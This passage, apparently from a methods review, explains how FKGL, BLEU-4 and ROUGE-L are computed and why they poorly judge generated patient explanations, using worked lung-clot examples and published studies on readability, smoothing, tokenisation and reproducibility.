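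Flesch Reading Ease uses the same two inputs but gives syllables nearly three times as much weight relative to sentence length. On these summaries its agreement was 0.32, about twice that of FKGL, and its advantage was similar in Cachola and colleagues' test. FKGL probably does worse because explaining a term lengthens the sentence, as the definition of ARDS did. FKGL is better suited to school texts, where both words and sentences tend to get longer for older pupils.

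The scientific summaries are also very short, averaging 66 words in 2.2 sentences, so a single extra full stop can lower the grade by about four. The collection has all three levels for each of the 10 papers, so differences in vocabulary between subjects affect the grades but are unrelated to the level. ScienceQA, by contrast, ranges from first-grade lines such as "A book tells a story" to eleventh-grade lessons on disputed word usage, and almost any measure of difficulty should detect some of that difference.

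The labels don't all measure the same thing either. The ScienceQA labels are the school grades for which the material was written, not readers' ratings of difficulty, so the 0.40 shows that FKGL partly follows the school curriculum. Cachola and colleagues point out that most readability formulas define a readable text by the years of schooling it requires, while a plain-language summary is meant to give an adult without expert knowledge an overall understanding of a paper.

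The labels for GPT-4's answers to "why" questions are people's impressions, and the number of words in an answer agreed with them better (0.46) than FKGL did. Belem and colleagues also sorted the reasons raters gave for 90 of the answers. Wording was the most common reason, but raters also often relied on things FKGL doesn't measure. They called answers elementary because of their examples or analogies, and assigned answers to high school or graduate level because of where the topic is usually taught.

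Medical text shows the same variation. In *MedReadMe* (2024), Jiang and Xu collected difficulty ratings for 4,520 sentences from 15 medical sources, including research abstracts, plain-language summaries and online reference works. The raters were university students, and the intended audience was people at about the end of high school. FKGL and the ratings both rise with difficulty. Their Pearson correlation was 0.74 for sentences from Cochrane's reviews but only 0.20 for sentences from the journal eLife, and averaged 0.48 over seven groups of sources.

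The number of words in the sentence did almost as well on its own, with an average of 0.47. For eLife it did far better than FKGL (0.51), so counting syllables made the prediction worse. In the scientific summaries, sentence length failed instead. The half of the formula that misleads depends on the texts, and a researcher who computes only the grade cannot tell which half it is.

Jiang and Xu then added the number of jargon terms to FKGL, which raised the average correlation to 0.69 and the eLife correlation to 0.64. Technical vocabulary therefore accounts for much of what FKGL misses in medical sentences. But the ratings are of single sentences, so we can't tell from them whether a definition in one sentence makes the next one easier.

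Research on text simplification gives FKGL little support. Cardon and Doğruöz (2025), in *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification*, compared eight readability formulas and 1,066 other text features with human ratings of simplified sentences and paragraphs. The strongest correlation with rated simplicity was only about 0.2 for sentences and 0.3 for paragraphs, and FKGL was not among the ten strongest measures for either. The strongest measure for paragraphs was the number of words. They argue that the field first needs to define clearly what it is trying to measure.

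### Surgeons' ratings of 90 answers

An explanation for a patient must also be correct and complete, which lay readers can't judge. Kara and Işık (2026), in *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, compared FKGL with specialists' opinions. They gave free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude 30 common questions from patients recovering from lumbar fusion, an operation that joins bones in the lower back. Each prompt asked for a clear, patient-friendly answer with any relevant warning signs.

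Three neurosurgeons who did not know which model had written which answer rated all 90 on four-point scales. Kara and Işık averaged the three ratings and calculated their Spearman correlations with FKGL. They did not reverse any signs, so the correlations would be negative if a lower grade level meant a better answer. The right-hand column gives the reliability of the averaged ratings, where 1 means that all the variation came from differences between answers rather than disagreement between surgeons.

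| What the surgeons rated | Correlation with FKGL | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.02 | 0.500 |
| Clarity | 0.15 | 0.445 |
| Completeness | −0.07 | 0.590 |
| Relevance | 0.03 | 0.353 |
| Patient safety | 0.12 | 0.494 |
| Overall quality (sum of the four ratings below accuracy) | 0.10 | 0.768 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant. The study also used two other formulas, and only one of the 18 correlations reached significance, about what chance would produce. That correlation (0.22) was between clarity and the Gunning Fog index, which combines sentence length with the share of long words. It was in the opposite of the expected direction, with the surgeons rating harder text as slightly clearer.

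Several features of the study could have hidden a real relationship. Unreliable ratings pull correlations towards zero, and a single surgeon's clarity rating had a reliability of only 0.211. The accuracy ratings also had a strong ceiling effect, with 207 of the 270 individual ratings (76.7 per cent) at the maximum of 4 and no answer averaging below 3. With so few poor answers, the study could hardly show whether FKGL separates good answers from poor ones. The FKGL scores also covered a narrow range, from 5.3 to 9.3.

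These problems don't fully explain the weak correlations. The overall quality score was fairly reliable, yet its correlation with FKGL was only 0.10, with higher-grade answers scoring slightly better. The clarity result matters more than the accuracy result because a readability formula might be expected to capture clarity. With 90 answers, the 95 per cent interval around the clarity correlation of 0.15 runs from roughly −0.06 to 0.35, so a marked tendency to rate low-grade answers as clearer would probably have shown up even with ratings this noisy. However, the surgeons were estimating what patients would find clear, and no patients took part.

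### When the grade is used to compare systems

Gemini would have ranked first in Kara and Işık's study if the lowest average grade level won, at 6.8 compared with 7.1 for ChatGPT and 7.2 for Claude. But it was also the least complete, averaging 3.60 out of 4 compared with 3.80 for ChatGPT and 3.81 for Claude, and both differences were statistically significant.

Among the individual answers, grade level was almost unrelated to completeness (−0.07), so they don't support the conclusion that simpler answers leave more out. Gemini's answers weren't short either, averaging 445 words, compared with 294 for ChatGPT and 462 for Claude. As Kara and Işık warn, formatting may account for some of Gemini's lead in readability, because the online tool that calculated the grades ended a sentence at every line break. The lead was only 0.4 grades, which is small enough for this to matter.

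In another comparison, the system with the lowest grade level also scored highest on accuracy. Hish, Nagendran and Compton (2026), in *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*, compared their own system, MIND, which draws its answers from patient-education material, with ChatGPT and OpenEvidence, a system for clinicians. On the 38 questions about the antidepressant escitalopram that MIND could answer, the mean grade levels were 8.8 for ChatGPT, 11.2 for MIND and 11.8 for OpenEvidence.

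Ten psychiatrists rated the answers from ChatGPT and MIND but not those from OpenEvidence. They judged ChatGPT accurate in 78.9 per cent of ratings and MIND in 71.6 per cent, and they preferred ChatGPT's answer 57.6 per cent of the time. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant, but Hish and colleagues call its size negligible, and agreement among the psychiatrists was slight. MIND scored higher on completeness, with 70.3 per cent to ChatGPT's 56.3 per cent.

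Length is a simpler explanation than grade level for both results. ChatGPT's answers averaged 45 words and MIND's 84, so ChatGPT made fewer statements that could be wrong and had less room to cover everything. Hish and colleagues suggest a similar trade-off between accuracy and completeness. In an automated rating from the same study, MIND scored highest on every quality, including clarity, despite its higher grade level. A reader could therefore use this study to argue that a lower grade level goes with better answers or with worse ones, depending on which quality is rated and who or what rates it.

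Alzughaibi (2026), in *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, reported a much larger difference in grade. The study used RadVLM, a model that writes radiology reports, to describe 3,000 chest X-rays. The "impression", the short conclusion of each report, had a mean grade of 11.72 when RadVLM wrote it and 15.33 when a radiologist did. Alzughaibi declined to treat this as a difference in quality and used FKGL only to describe the surface of the text.

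The other results support that caution. RadVLM averaged 0.251 on a measure of how many clinical facts and relationships matched the radiologist's description of the image, where 1 would be a perfect match. The software that extracts the facts makes mistakes, so even a faithful report would score below 1. A radiologist who reviewed 100 of the reports found stock phrasing in about 41, a finding on the wrong side of the body in about 6, and a reversed negation or degree of certainty in about 5. Writing "left" for "right" doesn't change the FKGL, because each word has one syllable.

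Even a gap of several grades may make no difference to the reader. For one normal X-ray, the radiologist wrote "No acute cardiopulmonary process" and RadVLM wrote "No acute cardiac or pulmonary abnormalities". By hand count, the first gets grade 21.4 and the second 18.2. The two mean much the same. A patient would struggle with either, and the doctors who usually read these reports would understand both.

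### Where a grade level is still useful

FKGL works best when texts differ widely in difficulty, and generated explanations often don't. *ELI-Why* found that explanations models tailored to different educational levels often fell within a similar, narrow range of complexity. In the lumbar fusion study, each model's scores typically varied by only about one grade around its average, while the formula's estimates for the original Navy passages were off from their measured difficulty by about two grades. Differences that small do little to justify ranking one answer or model above another.

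A very high grade is more informative, because an editor can check whether the reader needs the long sentences or words behind it. In an explanation at grade 14, the editor might find a 40-word sentence that should be split, or a disease name that should stay because the patient has to know it and the text already defines it. Cachola and colleagues describe such a false alarm, in which a summary for children about wind power gets grade 16.5 although a language-model judge gave it 4 out of 5 for readability.

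Hard texts can also get low grades, which is a reason not to treat a low grade as a pass. The same judge gave 1 out of 5 to a medical abstract about "GCDC", a bile acid. Its grade level is only 10.0, partly because it is full of short abbreviations. Averages for whole collections can mislead in the same way. Abstracts of computer-science papers, written for experts, averaged grade 11.5, while a collection of plain-language health summaries averaged 14.1. A filter that rejects texts above grade 12 would pass the typical computer-science abstract and reject the typical health summary.

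Cachola and colleagues recommend dropping FKGL for plain-language summaries and using Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau alongside language-model judges. Their data support this, but they did not test whether either formula's lead over FKGL could be due to chance. A team that keeps FKGL for screening could allow for the formula's error by flagging only texts that score well above the target, for example at grade 12 or higher for material aimed at grade 8. None of these studies tested a particular cut-off, so the team would need to check on its own material how many hard texts the cut-off catches and how many good ones it wrongly flags.

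## How BLEU-4 is computed and what it rewards

Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 for machine translation, where developers changed their programs often and could not pay people to judge the output after every change. *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) quotes their aim of letting developers quickly "weed out bad ideas from good ideas".

A developer would typically run a program over a test set of two or three thousand sentences and get one score for the whole set. Ideally, each sentence came with several human translations to serve as references. BLEU allows for differences in word choice only through these multiple references, as Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn explain in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006).

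Studies of generated explanations usually have one reference per case, and some score each explanation separately. Their references are also less predictable than translations, because a clinician who explains a scan chooses what to mention and how much to write, while a translator has to convey what the source sentence contains. McKinney and colleagues note that overlap metrics date from work on shorter, more constrained texts and are often inadequate for the long answers that language models give.

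### The calculation

The program first splits both texts into words. For the lung-clot texts, suppose it also ignores capital letters and punctuation and treats each text as one continuous sequence of words.

It then finds what share of the candidate's single words also occur in the reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. These four shares are the n-gram precisions. A candidate could inflate them by repeating a common word, so the program "clips" the counts, crediting each n-gram at most as often as it occurs in the reference. Lee, Li and colleagues give the classic example in *Source code for nltk.translate.bleu_score*, the BLEU program in the Python library NLTK. Every word of the candidate "the the the the the the the" occurs in the reference "the cat is on the mat", but the reference contains "the" only twice, so the single-word precision is 2/7 instead of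 7/7.

With $C(g)$ for the number of times an n-gram $g$ occurs in the candidate and $R(g)$ for the number of times it occurs in the reference, the clipped precision is

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(C(g),\,R(g)\big)}{\sum_g C(g)}$$

where the sums run over the candidate's distinct n-grams of length $n$. If there are several references, $R(g)$ is the highest count in any one of them.

Precision alone would favour very short candidates, since "Your scan shows a small clot" matches the reference perfectly and leaves out most of it. BLEU therefore multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, which depends on the candidate's length $c$ and the reference's length $r$ in words. The full formula is

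$$\text{BLEU-4} = BP \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c < r \end{cases}$$

The fourth root of the product is the geometric mean of the four precisions. Unlike an ordinary average, it is zero if any of them is zero. The final score ranges from 0 to 1, and a candidate identical to the reference scores 1 if it has at least four words.

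The reference in the lung-clot example has 25 words. Text A is the safe paraphrase, and Text B is the copy without "do not".

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Single words found in the reference | 11 of 24 | 23 of 23 |
| Two-word runs | 4 of 23 | 21 of 22 |
| Three-word runs | 1 of 22 | 19 of 21 |
| Four-word runs | 0 of 21 | 17 of 20 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.959 | 0.917 |
| BLEU-4 | 0 | 0.85 |

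The longest run of words that Text A shares with the reference is "the blood thinner". With no four-word match, Text A gets the lowest possible BLEU-4 score, while the text with the instruction for a patient to stop treatment gets 0.85.

### What the missing "do not" costs

All 23 words of Text B occur in the reference, so its single-word precision is 1. The deletion puts "and" next to "stop", a pair that isn't in the reference, so one two-word run, two three-word runs and three four-word runs don't match. This lowers the geometric mean of the precisions from 1 to 0.93. Text B is two words shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty lowers the score to 0.85.

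Deleting "a small" instead would give "Your scan shows clot in the left lung". The patient would lose a minor detail, but the counts and the score would be the same as for Text B. Callison-Burch and colleagues explain that BLEU gives every word equal weight, so leaving out an important word lowers the score no more than leaving out a trivial one.

BLEU also doesn't recognise synonyms unless one of the references uses them. Changing "small" to "little" in a copy of the reference lowers its score from 1 to 0.89, and so does changing "left" to "right", which puts the clot in the wrong lung. Kané, Kocyigit and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators*, describe how a few added negation words can reverse a text's meaning and leave its score high, while a faithful paraphrase can score low.

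Length matters more than either kind of change. A candidate that contains only the reference's first sentence, with nothing about treatment, has perfect precision and a brevity penalty of 0.22, so it scores 0.22 and beats Text A. BLEU has no separate penalty for long candidates, but every extra word that isn't in the reference lowers precision. If a model reproduced the reference word for word and added 25 words of advice that matched nothing in it, the score would be 0.48, however useful the advice. Language models often write more than the clinician did, and BLEU penalizes helpful additions in the same way as padding or invented facts.

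### Why scores from different studies are hard to compare

Text A scores zero because one row in the table is empty. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) points out that zero scores are rare when a program scores a whole test set, because the program adds up the matches from all the texts before dividing. Zero scores are common when short texts are scored one at a time, so many programs apply smoothing, which replaces a zero count with a small positive number.

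There are several ways to smooth zero counts. The widely used program sacreBLEU, which Post released with the 2018 paper, uses "exponential" smoothing by default. The first n-gram length without a match counts as half a match, the next as a quarter, and so on. Text A's 0/21 becomes 1/42, which raises its BLEU-4 from 0 to 0.09. NLTK applies no smoothing unless the user asks for it.

The table below shows the effect of some common settings. Except in the last row, the texts have no capitals or punctuation.

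| Setting | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0 | 0.85 |
| "Floor": a zero count becomes 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Exponential | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| "Add-k": one extra match and one extra run for each length above one word | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| Exponential, with capitals and punctuation kept (sacreBLEU's defaults) | 0.11 | 0.86 |

No setting ranks the two texts correctly. Text A's score more than doubles between "floor" and "add-k" smoothing, and a reader who didn't know the settings could wrongly attribute a difference like that to a better model.

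The BLEU score also depends on whether the program pools the texts. If a study consisted of just these two candidates, a paper could report any of three figures as "the BLEU score". The mean of the candidates' separate scores is 0.42 without smoothing and 0.47 with exponential smoothing. Adding up the matches and lengths of both texts before computing the score, as Papineni and colleagues intended, gives 0.50.

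The last row of the table differs from the third because of tokenisation, which is how a program splits text into units. Keeping the full stops gives Text A some extra matches, such as "lung" followed by a full stop, but keeping the capitals removes a match between "your" and "Your". Hyphens can also affect the score, since a program may count "follow-up" as one word or two.

Post measured the effect of such choices by scoring one system's translations from a 2017 competition in several ways. On translation research's usual 0–100 scale, its German-to-English score ranged from 31.2 to 33.0, depending on how the text was split into tokens. Ignoring capitalization raised the highest score to 34.2. Post notes that many papers report improvements smaller than these differences.

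More references also raise the score, because they give the candidate more chances to match. The same system's English-to-Finnish translations scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. In the lung-clot example, a second clinician might have started with "We found a small clot in your left lung". That sentence would give Text A two matching four-word runs and remove the zero.

NLTK reports BLEU scores from 0 to 1 and sacreBLEU from 0 to 100, so NoteAid-Chatbot's 0.153 would be 15.3 on sacreBLEU's scale. "BLEU" without a number usually means BLEU-4, but some studies count only shorter runs of words, which produces higher scores. Text A gets 0.44 if the program counts only single words and 0.27 if it counts runs of one and two words.

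Researchers often leave these details out. Post tried to find the settings behind seven influential translation papers and could not determine them clearly for four. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, examined 110 papers from two 2023 conferences. BLEU was the most common type of metric, and 63.6 per cent of the papers that used it gave no implementation details. Across all metrics, researchers gave no reason for their choice in 76.9 per cent of cases.

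The choice of metrics also varies widely, as a more recent survey from another field shows. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (Heumüller and Ortmeier, 2025) covers 24 studies of software that reviews code changes, for example by writing comments on them. The studies used 48 different task-metric pairs, 22 of which appeared in only one paper.

sacreBLEU makes the settings simple to report. It prints a short line listing the number of references, the treatment of capitals, the tokeniser, the smoothing method and the software version, and Schmidtová and colleagues recommend that authors publish it. Even with identical settings, two studies of explanations will normally have different cases and references, so a BLEU of 0.15 in one and 0.10 in the other doesn't show which model explains better.

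### Many texts with the same score

BLEU rewards correct word order only within runs of up to four words. To estimate how many reorderings this allows, Callison-Burch and colleagues cut a candidate wherever two neighbouring words do not form a pair found in the reference. Rearranging the pieces breaks none of the matching runs, so the score can't fall. A candidate with $k$ words and $b$ matching pairs has $k-b$ pieces, which can be arranged in $(k-b)!$ orders. One 18-word translation in the paper had 10 matching pairs and therefore at least 40,320 orders that score as well as the original. For some translations in a 2005 competition, the number was above $10^{73}$.

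Text A has 24 words and four matching word pairs. Keeping those pairs together leaves 20 pieces, which can be arranged in more than a quintillion orders. One of them is "Stop to you tell we unless night and morning each the blood thinner taking keep left lung your clot in little a found we". It has the same BLEU-4 as Text A under every setting in the table above except the last, where the score depends on where the punctuation goes.

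A language model is unlikely to write that sentence, and Callison-Burch and colleagues acknowledge that their scrambled variants are artificial. They argue that texts of very different quality can share a score. The formula also allows fewer orders as a candidate gets closer to the reference, and only two for Text B. BLEU therefore constrains a text least when its score is low, as the scores of generated explanations often are. All four models in the NoteAid-Chatbot table scored below 0.16.

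BLEU also failed in practice at the 2005 competition. Seven entries translated Arabic news into English, and the one that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. For that entry, English speakers had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. The other six were fully automatic systems of the same type, and most had been tuned using BLEU. Across those six, BLEU accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in the judges' ratings of how much meaning the translations preserved. With the edited entry included, it accounted for 14 per cent.

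Callison-Burch and colleagues then compared two statistical systems, which learn from existing translations, with Systran, which uses hand-written rules. They trained one of the statistical systems on only 1/64 of the available data to bring its BLEU score just above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and Systran's ratings were far better than its BLEU score suggested.

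"Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research" (2006) concluded that BLEU is suitable for comparing systems that work in similar ways, but not systems with very different approaches. Studies of explanations often compare very different systems. For instance, a model trained on clinicians' explanations will tend to pick up their stock phrases, so it may score higher on BLEU than a general-purpose model even if both serve patients equally well.

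### Where BLEU has proved useful

Reiter's review collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Its standards came from medicine, where researchers ask whether a laboratory measurement can stand in for a health outcome. A correlation of at least 0.85 counted as high, and one between 0.70 and 0.85 as medium. Most correlations for whole translation systems were medium or high. Correlations were poor for single translations and for other kinds of generated text, whether systems or single texts were compared.

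Even for translation systems, BLEU's correlation with human rankings was hard to predict. In an annual news translation competition, the correlation for English-to-German systems was −0.43 in 2009 and 0.83 in 2013. Only one of the 34 papers compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the texts, and all the correlations in that paper were low or negative.

Reiter concluded that the evidence supports BLEU as a development tool for machine translation, but not for evaluating other types of system or individual texts, or as the main evidence that a new method works. The evidence therefore does not support using BLEU to score a single patient explanation, which is an individual text and not a machine translation. However, the papers Reiter reviewed date from 2017 or earlier, so they do not cover today's language models.

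BLEU did better in a more recent study. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 889 requests from a website where users compare two chatbots' answers and pick the better one. They had other language models write up to five references for each request, then checked how often the answer with the higher BLEU score was the one the user preferred. With five references, BLEU matched the user's choice 74.2 per cent of the time. Reward models, which developers train to predict such preferences, matched it about 77 per cent of the time, and always choosing the longer answer matched it 65.1 per cent of the time.

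BLEU can score better answers higher partly because good answers to the same request often share facts and formatting. When a user asked for the world population in 2000, the better answer gave the same figure as the reference, 6.1 billion, and the worse one gave a different number. Chang and colleagues trained three small models with BLEU as the reward. On four tests of how well models follow instructions, the results came close to those from training with a reward model, and computing BLEU was up to 48 times faster.

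These results depended heavily on the references. With a single reference from a strong model, agreement was above 72 per cent, but with one from a very weak model it fell to 60.9 per cent, lower than the agreement from always choosing the longer answer. Agreement was also lower when the references differed greatly in length from the answers. BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because a correct result can take many forms. The users stated which of two answers they preferred, and no expert checked whether either was safe to act on. Text B would read well to a patient who did not know that its instruction was wrong.

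BLEU is still practical because it costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same score for the same texts and settings. Callison-Burch and colleagues thought these advantages justified keeping it for tracking broad changes to a single system. A team adjusting its instructions to one model could use BLEU this way, with the same cases and references each time, to notice when the model's wording suddenly becomes less like the clinicians'.

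They also warned against using BLEU to monitor improvements that affect only a few texts in a test set, and critical errors often occur in only a few texts. If one of 200 explanations is Text B, restoring its missing "do not" raises the mean BLEU score by less than 0.001.

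## How ROUGE-L is computed and how it differs from BLEU-4

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) is a family of scores for summaries that Lin introduced in 2004. BLEU is based on precision, the share of the candidate's wording that also occurs in the reference, whereas ROUGE was originally based on recall, the share of the reference's wording that also occurs in the candidate. Recall suits summaries because it falls when a summary leaves out important content.

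ROUGE-1 counts shared single words and ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs, while ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. In Lin's tests on 100-word summaries of single news articles, systems' average ROUGE-L scores correlated with human judgements of content at 0.83 in one year's data and 0.99 in the next. For 100-word summaries of several articles, the correlations were only 0.49 to 0.62 when Lin scored the summaries against a single reference. For 200- or 400-word summaries of several articles, scored against several references, they were 0.81 to 0.88.

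### Finding the longest common subsequence

A subsequence of a text is what remains after deleting any number of words and keeping the rest in order. The longest common subsequence of "in the left lung" and "in your left lung" is "in left lung", which has three words. The matching words don't have to be next to each other.

A program finds the longest common subsequence by filling in a table, with one text down the side and the other across the top. Checking every subsequence would take too long, since the 25-word lung-clot reference alone has over 33 million.

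| | in | your | left | lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **in** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **the** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **left** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **lung** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each cell gives the length of the longest common subsequence up to that row and column, so the bottom right cell gives the answer for the full texts. With $x_i$ for word $i$ of one text and $y_j$ for word $j$ of the other, the rule, which Google Cloud's *Evaluate Summarization* also sets out, is

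$$L(i,j) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i=0 \text{ or } j=0 \\ L(i-1,\,j-1)+1 & \text{if } x_i = y_j \\ \max\big(L(i-1,\,j),\;L(i,\,j-1)\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When two words match, the program fills their cell with 1 plus the number diagonally up and to the left. Otherwise it copies the larger of the numbers directly above and directly to the left.

Dividing the final length $L$ by the reference's length $m$ gives recall, $R = L/m$, and dividing it by the candidate's length $n$ gives precision, $P = L/n$. The F-score combines the two:

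$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R+\beta^2 P}$$

With $\beta = 1$, recall and precision count equally and the result is called F1. A larger $\beta$ gives recall more weight. Lin's original evaluations used recall alone, which was reasonable because the summaries had a set length. Newer systems write summaries of varying length, and recall favours long ones, so researchers switched to F1 after 2016 (Sun, Shapira and colleagues, 2019, *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*). In papers today, "ROUGE-L" usually refers to the F1 score.

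For Text A, the safe paraphrase, the longest common subsequence with the reference is "a clot in left lung the blood thinner and stop". Text B, which lacks the words "do not", is a subsequence of the reference.

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Longest common subsequence | 10 words | 23 words |
| Precision | 10/24 = 0.42 | 23/23 = 1.00 |
| Recall | 10/25 = 0.40 | 23/25 = 0.92 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.41 | 0.96 |

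ROUGE-L is kinder to the paraphrase than BLEU-4, which gave it zero, but it still scores the dangerous text more than twice as high.

### Where ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 disagree

Text A scores above zero on ROUGE-L because the metric allows gaps between matching words. The text shares 11 words with the reference, and ROUGE-L counts all of them except "your", which is out of order.

ROUGE-L also responds to the order of the whole text. The scrambled version of Text A that begins "Stop to you tell we" has the same BLEU-4 as Text A, but its ROUGE-L is only 0.16. Lin's example shows a limit. With "police killed the gunman" as the reference, "the gunman police killed" scores 0.5, because the longest common subsequence can include "the gunman" or "police killed" but not both. "The gunman kill police", which reverses who did what, also scores 0.5.

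Small changes lower ROUGE-L less than they lower BLEU-4. Changing "left" to "right" in a copy of the reference removes one match out of 25 and lowers ROUGE-L to 0.96. BLEU-4 falls to 0.89 because the change also breaks every run of two to four words that contains "left". Omissions also lower ROUGE-L less. A candidate with only the reference's first sentence, and so no advice on treatment, scores 0.57 on ROUGE-L and 0.22 on BLEU-4.

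ROUGE-L and BLEU can rank the same model's results on two datasets in opposite order. In *Magical*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to rewrite medical research for lay readers and scored them against published lay summaries. On a scale of 0 to 100, one small model had a higher ROUGE-L on summaries from the journal eLife than on Cochrane's (40.3 versus 37.2), but a lower BLEU (5.6 versus 10.2). This is possible because texts about the same research can share many words in roughly the same order but few exact phrases.

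### Settings that change the score

Stemming strips word endings before the comparison. It turns "taking" into "take", which gives Text A an eleventh match and raises its ROUGE-L from 0.41 to 0.45. Text B's score doesn't change. Google's *Python ROUGE Implementation*, a widely used package, offers stemming as an option, and Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score* has it off by default.

Some programs can also remove very common words. The original ROUGE program had a list of about 600, which according to Google included numbers and the names of days and months. Those words matter in instructions for taking medicine. Such lists usually also contain "do" and "not". Removing those two words from both texts makes Text B identical to the reference, so it scores a perfect 1.00.

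The treatment of sentences often affects ROUGE-L scores more than any other setting. Lin defined one version of ROUGE-L for single sentences and another for whole summaries. The summary version compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence and counts the reference words that match in any comparison. Google's package calls the first version "rougeL", which ignores line breaks and treats a text as one long sequence, and the second "rougeLsum", which treats each line break as the end of a sentence. Hugging Face's package wraps the same code.

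Suppose a candidate contains both sentences of the lung-clot reference, word for word, but gives the treatment advice first. Under "rougeL" the longest common subsequence is the 15-word second sentence, so the score is 0.60. Under "rougeLsum" the score is 1.00 if the candidate has a line break between its sentences or the user has told the program to split the text, and 0.60 otherwise. Chatbots often put line breaks in their answers and clinicians may not, so layout can affect this score as it affects FKGL.

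Published clinical work probably mixes the two versions. In *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, Hou, Bert and colleagues (2025) scored generated summaries of cancer patients' cases. One of their models had a ROUGE-1 of 0.352 and a ROUGE-L of 0.234, a gap of 12 points on the 0–100 scale. The gap was 2 points for Liao and colleagues' small model on Cochrane. Ignoring sentence boundaries lowers ROUGE-L and leaves ROUGE-1 unchanged, so we would expect a difference like this if the teams had used different versions, although the texts differed too.

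### Thousands of papers with doubtful scores

In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) measured how much such choices matter, using a summariser that copies the first three sentences of a news article. Each change below is relative to F1 from the original program, ROUGE-1.5.5, with its default settings.

| Change in settings | Effect on ROUGE-L (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| No sentence boundaries | −11.17 |
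| Sentences end at every full stop character | −3.44 |
| Common words removed | −0.99 |
| Stemming | +1.31 |
| Recall reported instead of F1 | +9.92 |

The five best models on the same collection of articles differed by an average of 0.53 points, less than half the change that stemming alone produces.

Grusky also reviewed 2,834 papers that reported ROUGE scores. Of these, 5 per cent listed their settings and 35 per cent named the software. Only 20 per cent gave enough information, in the paper or its published code, for someone else to repeat the calculation. Grusky compares this with the 39 per cent of psychology studies that a large project replicated, although that project reran whole experiments, while Grusky only checked whether the details were available. In a later survey by Schmidtová and colleagues, 62.6 per cent of the 2023 papers that used ROUGE gave no implementation details.

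Naming the software doesn't guarantee a correct score. Grusky ran 17 unofficial packages on about 13,000 summaries and compared the results with those of ROUGE-1.5.5. Only one package was fully correct, and its distributor also supplied a faulty one with the same name. Of the papers that named their software, 755 (76 per cent) used a package with errors. Grusky estimates that the true number is above 2,000, assuming that papers that named no software used faulty packages equally often.

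Some errors are large. One package treated every letter as a word, which raised the three-sentence summariser's ROUGE-L from 36.58 to 73.89. The best real model in the comparison scored 44.57. A Microsoft package popular in image captioning research used $\beta = 1.2$ instead of 1, apparently because its developers had confused two settings of the original program. Other cases are more debatable. Google's "rougeL" differed from ROUGE-1.5.5 on 97 per cent of the summaries, but Google documents that this version ignores line breaks. Without stemming, its "rougeLsum" matched the original every time.

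A study of explanations can avoid most of this by stating the package and its version, which of the two ROUGE-L variants it used, whether it applied stemming, and whether it reports recall or F1.

### Longer answers and added definitions

A good explanation for a patient often contains things the clinician's reference doesn't. If a model copies the lung-clot reference exactly and adds "A blood thinner is a medicine that stops clots from growing," recall is still 1.00, but the 11 extra words lower precision to 25/36 and F1 to 0.82. The patient gets everything in the reference plus a definition, but the explanation scores well below Text B's 0.96.

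Recall would rank these two texts correctly, 1.00 to 0.92. But recall would still be 1.00 if the added sentence were "You can stop taking it whenever you feel better."

Definitions can hurt the score, depending on who wrote the references. Liao and colleagues found that eLife's lay summaries were longer than the expert texts, while those from Cochrane and the journal PLOS Genetics were shorter. They explain that some lay summaries add background on technical terms and others mainly cut detail. A model that defines every term would tend to score better against references that add background than against those that cut detail, even if readers found its explanations equally helpful in both cases.

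ROUGE-L works worst with very short references. If the reference answer is "Paris" and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris", precision is 1/6 and F1 is 0.29. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined a rule common in research on factual errors, which counts any answer with a ROUGE-L below 0.3 as wrong and so would reject the reply about Paris. In a sample of 200 answers that people had also checked, only 40 per cent of those the rule rejected were wrong. The sample was chosen to include many cases where ROUGE-L and a language-model judge disagreed, so the rule would probably do better on ordinary answers.

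When references are longer, F1 can keep rewarding extra text after a summary has passed the reference's length. Sun and colleagues had four systems summarise news articles at a range of lengths, from 50 to 300 words for three of the systems. As the summaries grew, recall rose and precision fell. F1 climbed steeply at first, then declined slowly beyond about 100 words, although *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) reports that the human summaries in this collection average only about 55 words. Even a program that picked sentences at random improved its ROUGE-1 from 0.245 at 43 words to 0.296 at 85 words. Sun and colleagues measured ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, but ROUGE-L has the same trade-off between recall and precision.

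Longer answers to open questions are on the declining part of that curve. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) found that ROUGE-L tended to fall as answers got longer. A model can therefore gain or lose several points through length alone, depending on how long its answers already are.

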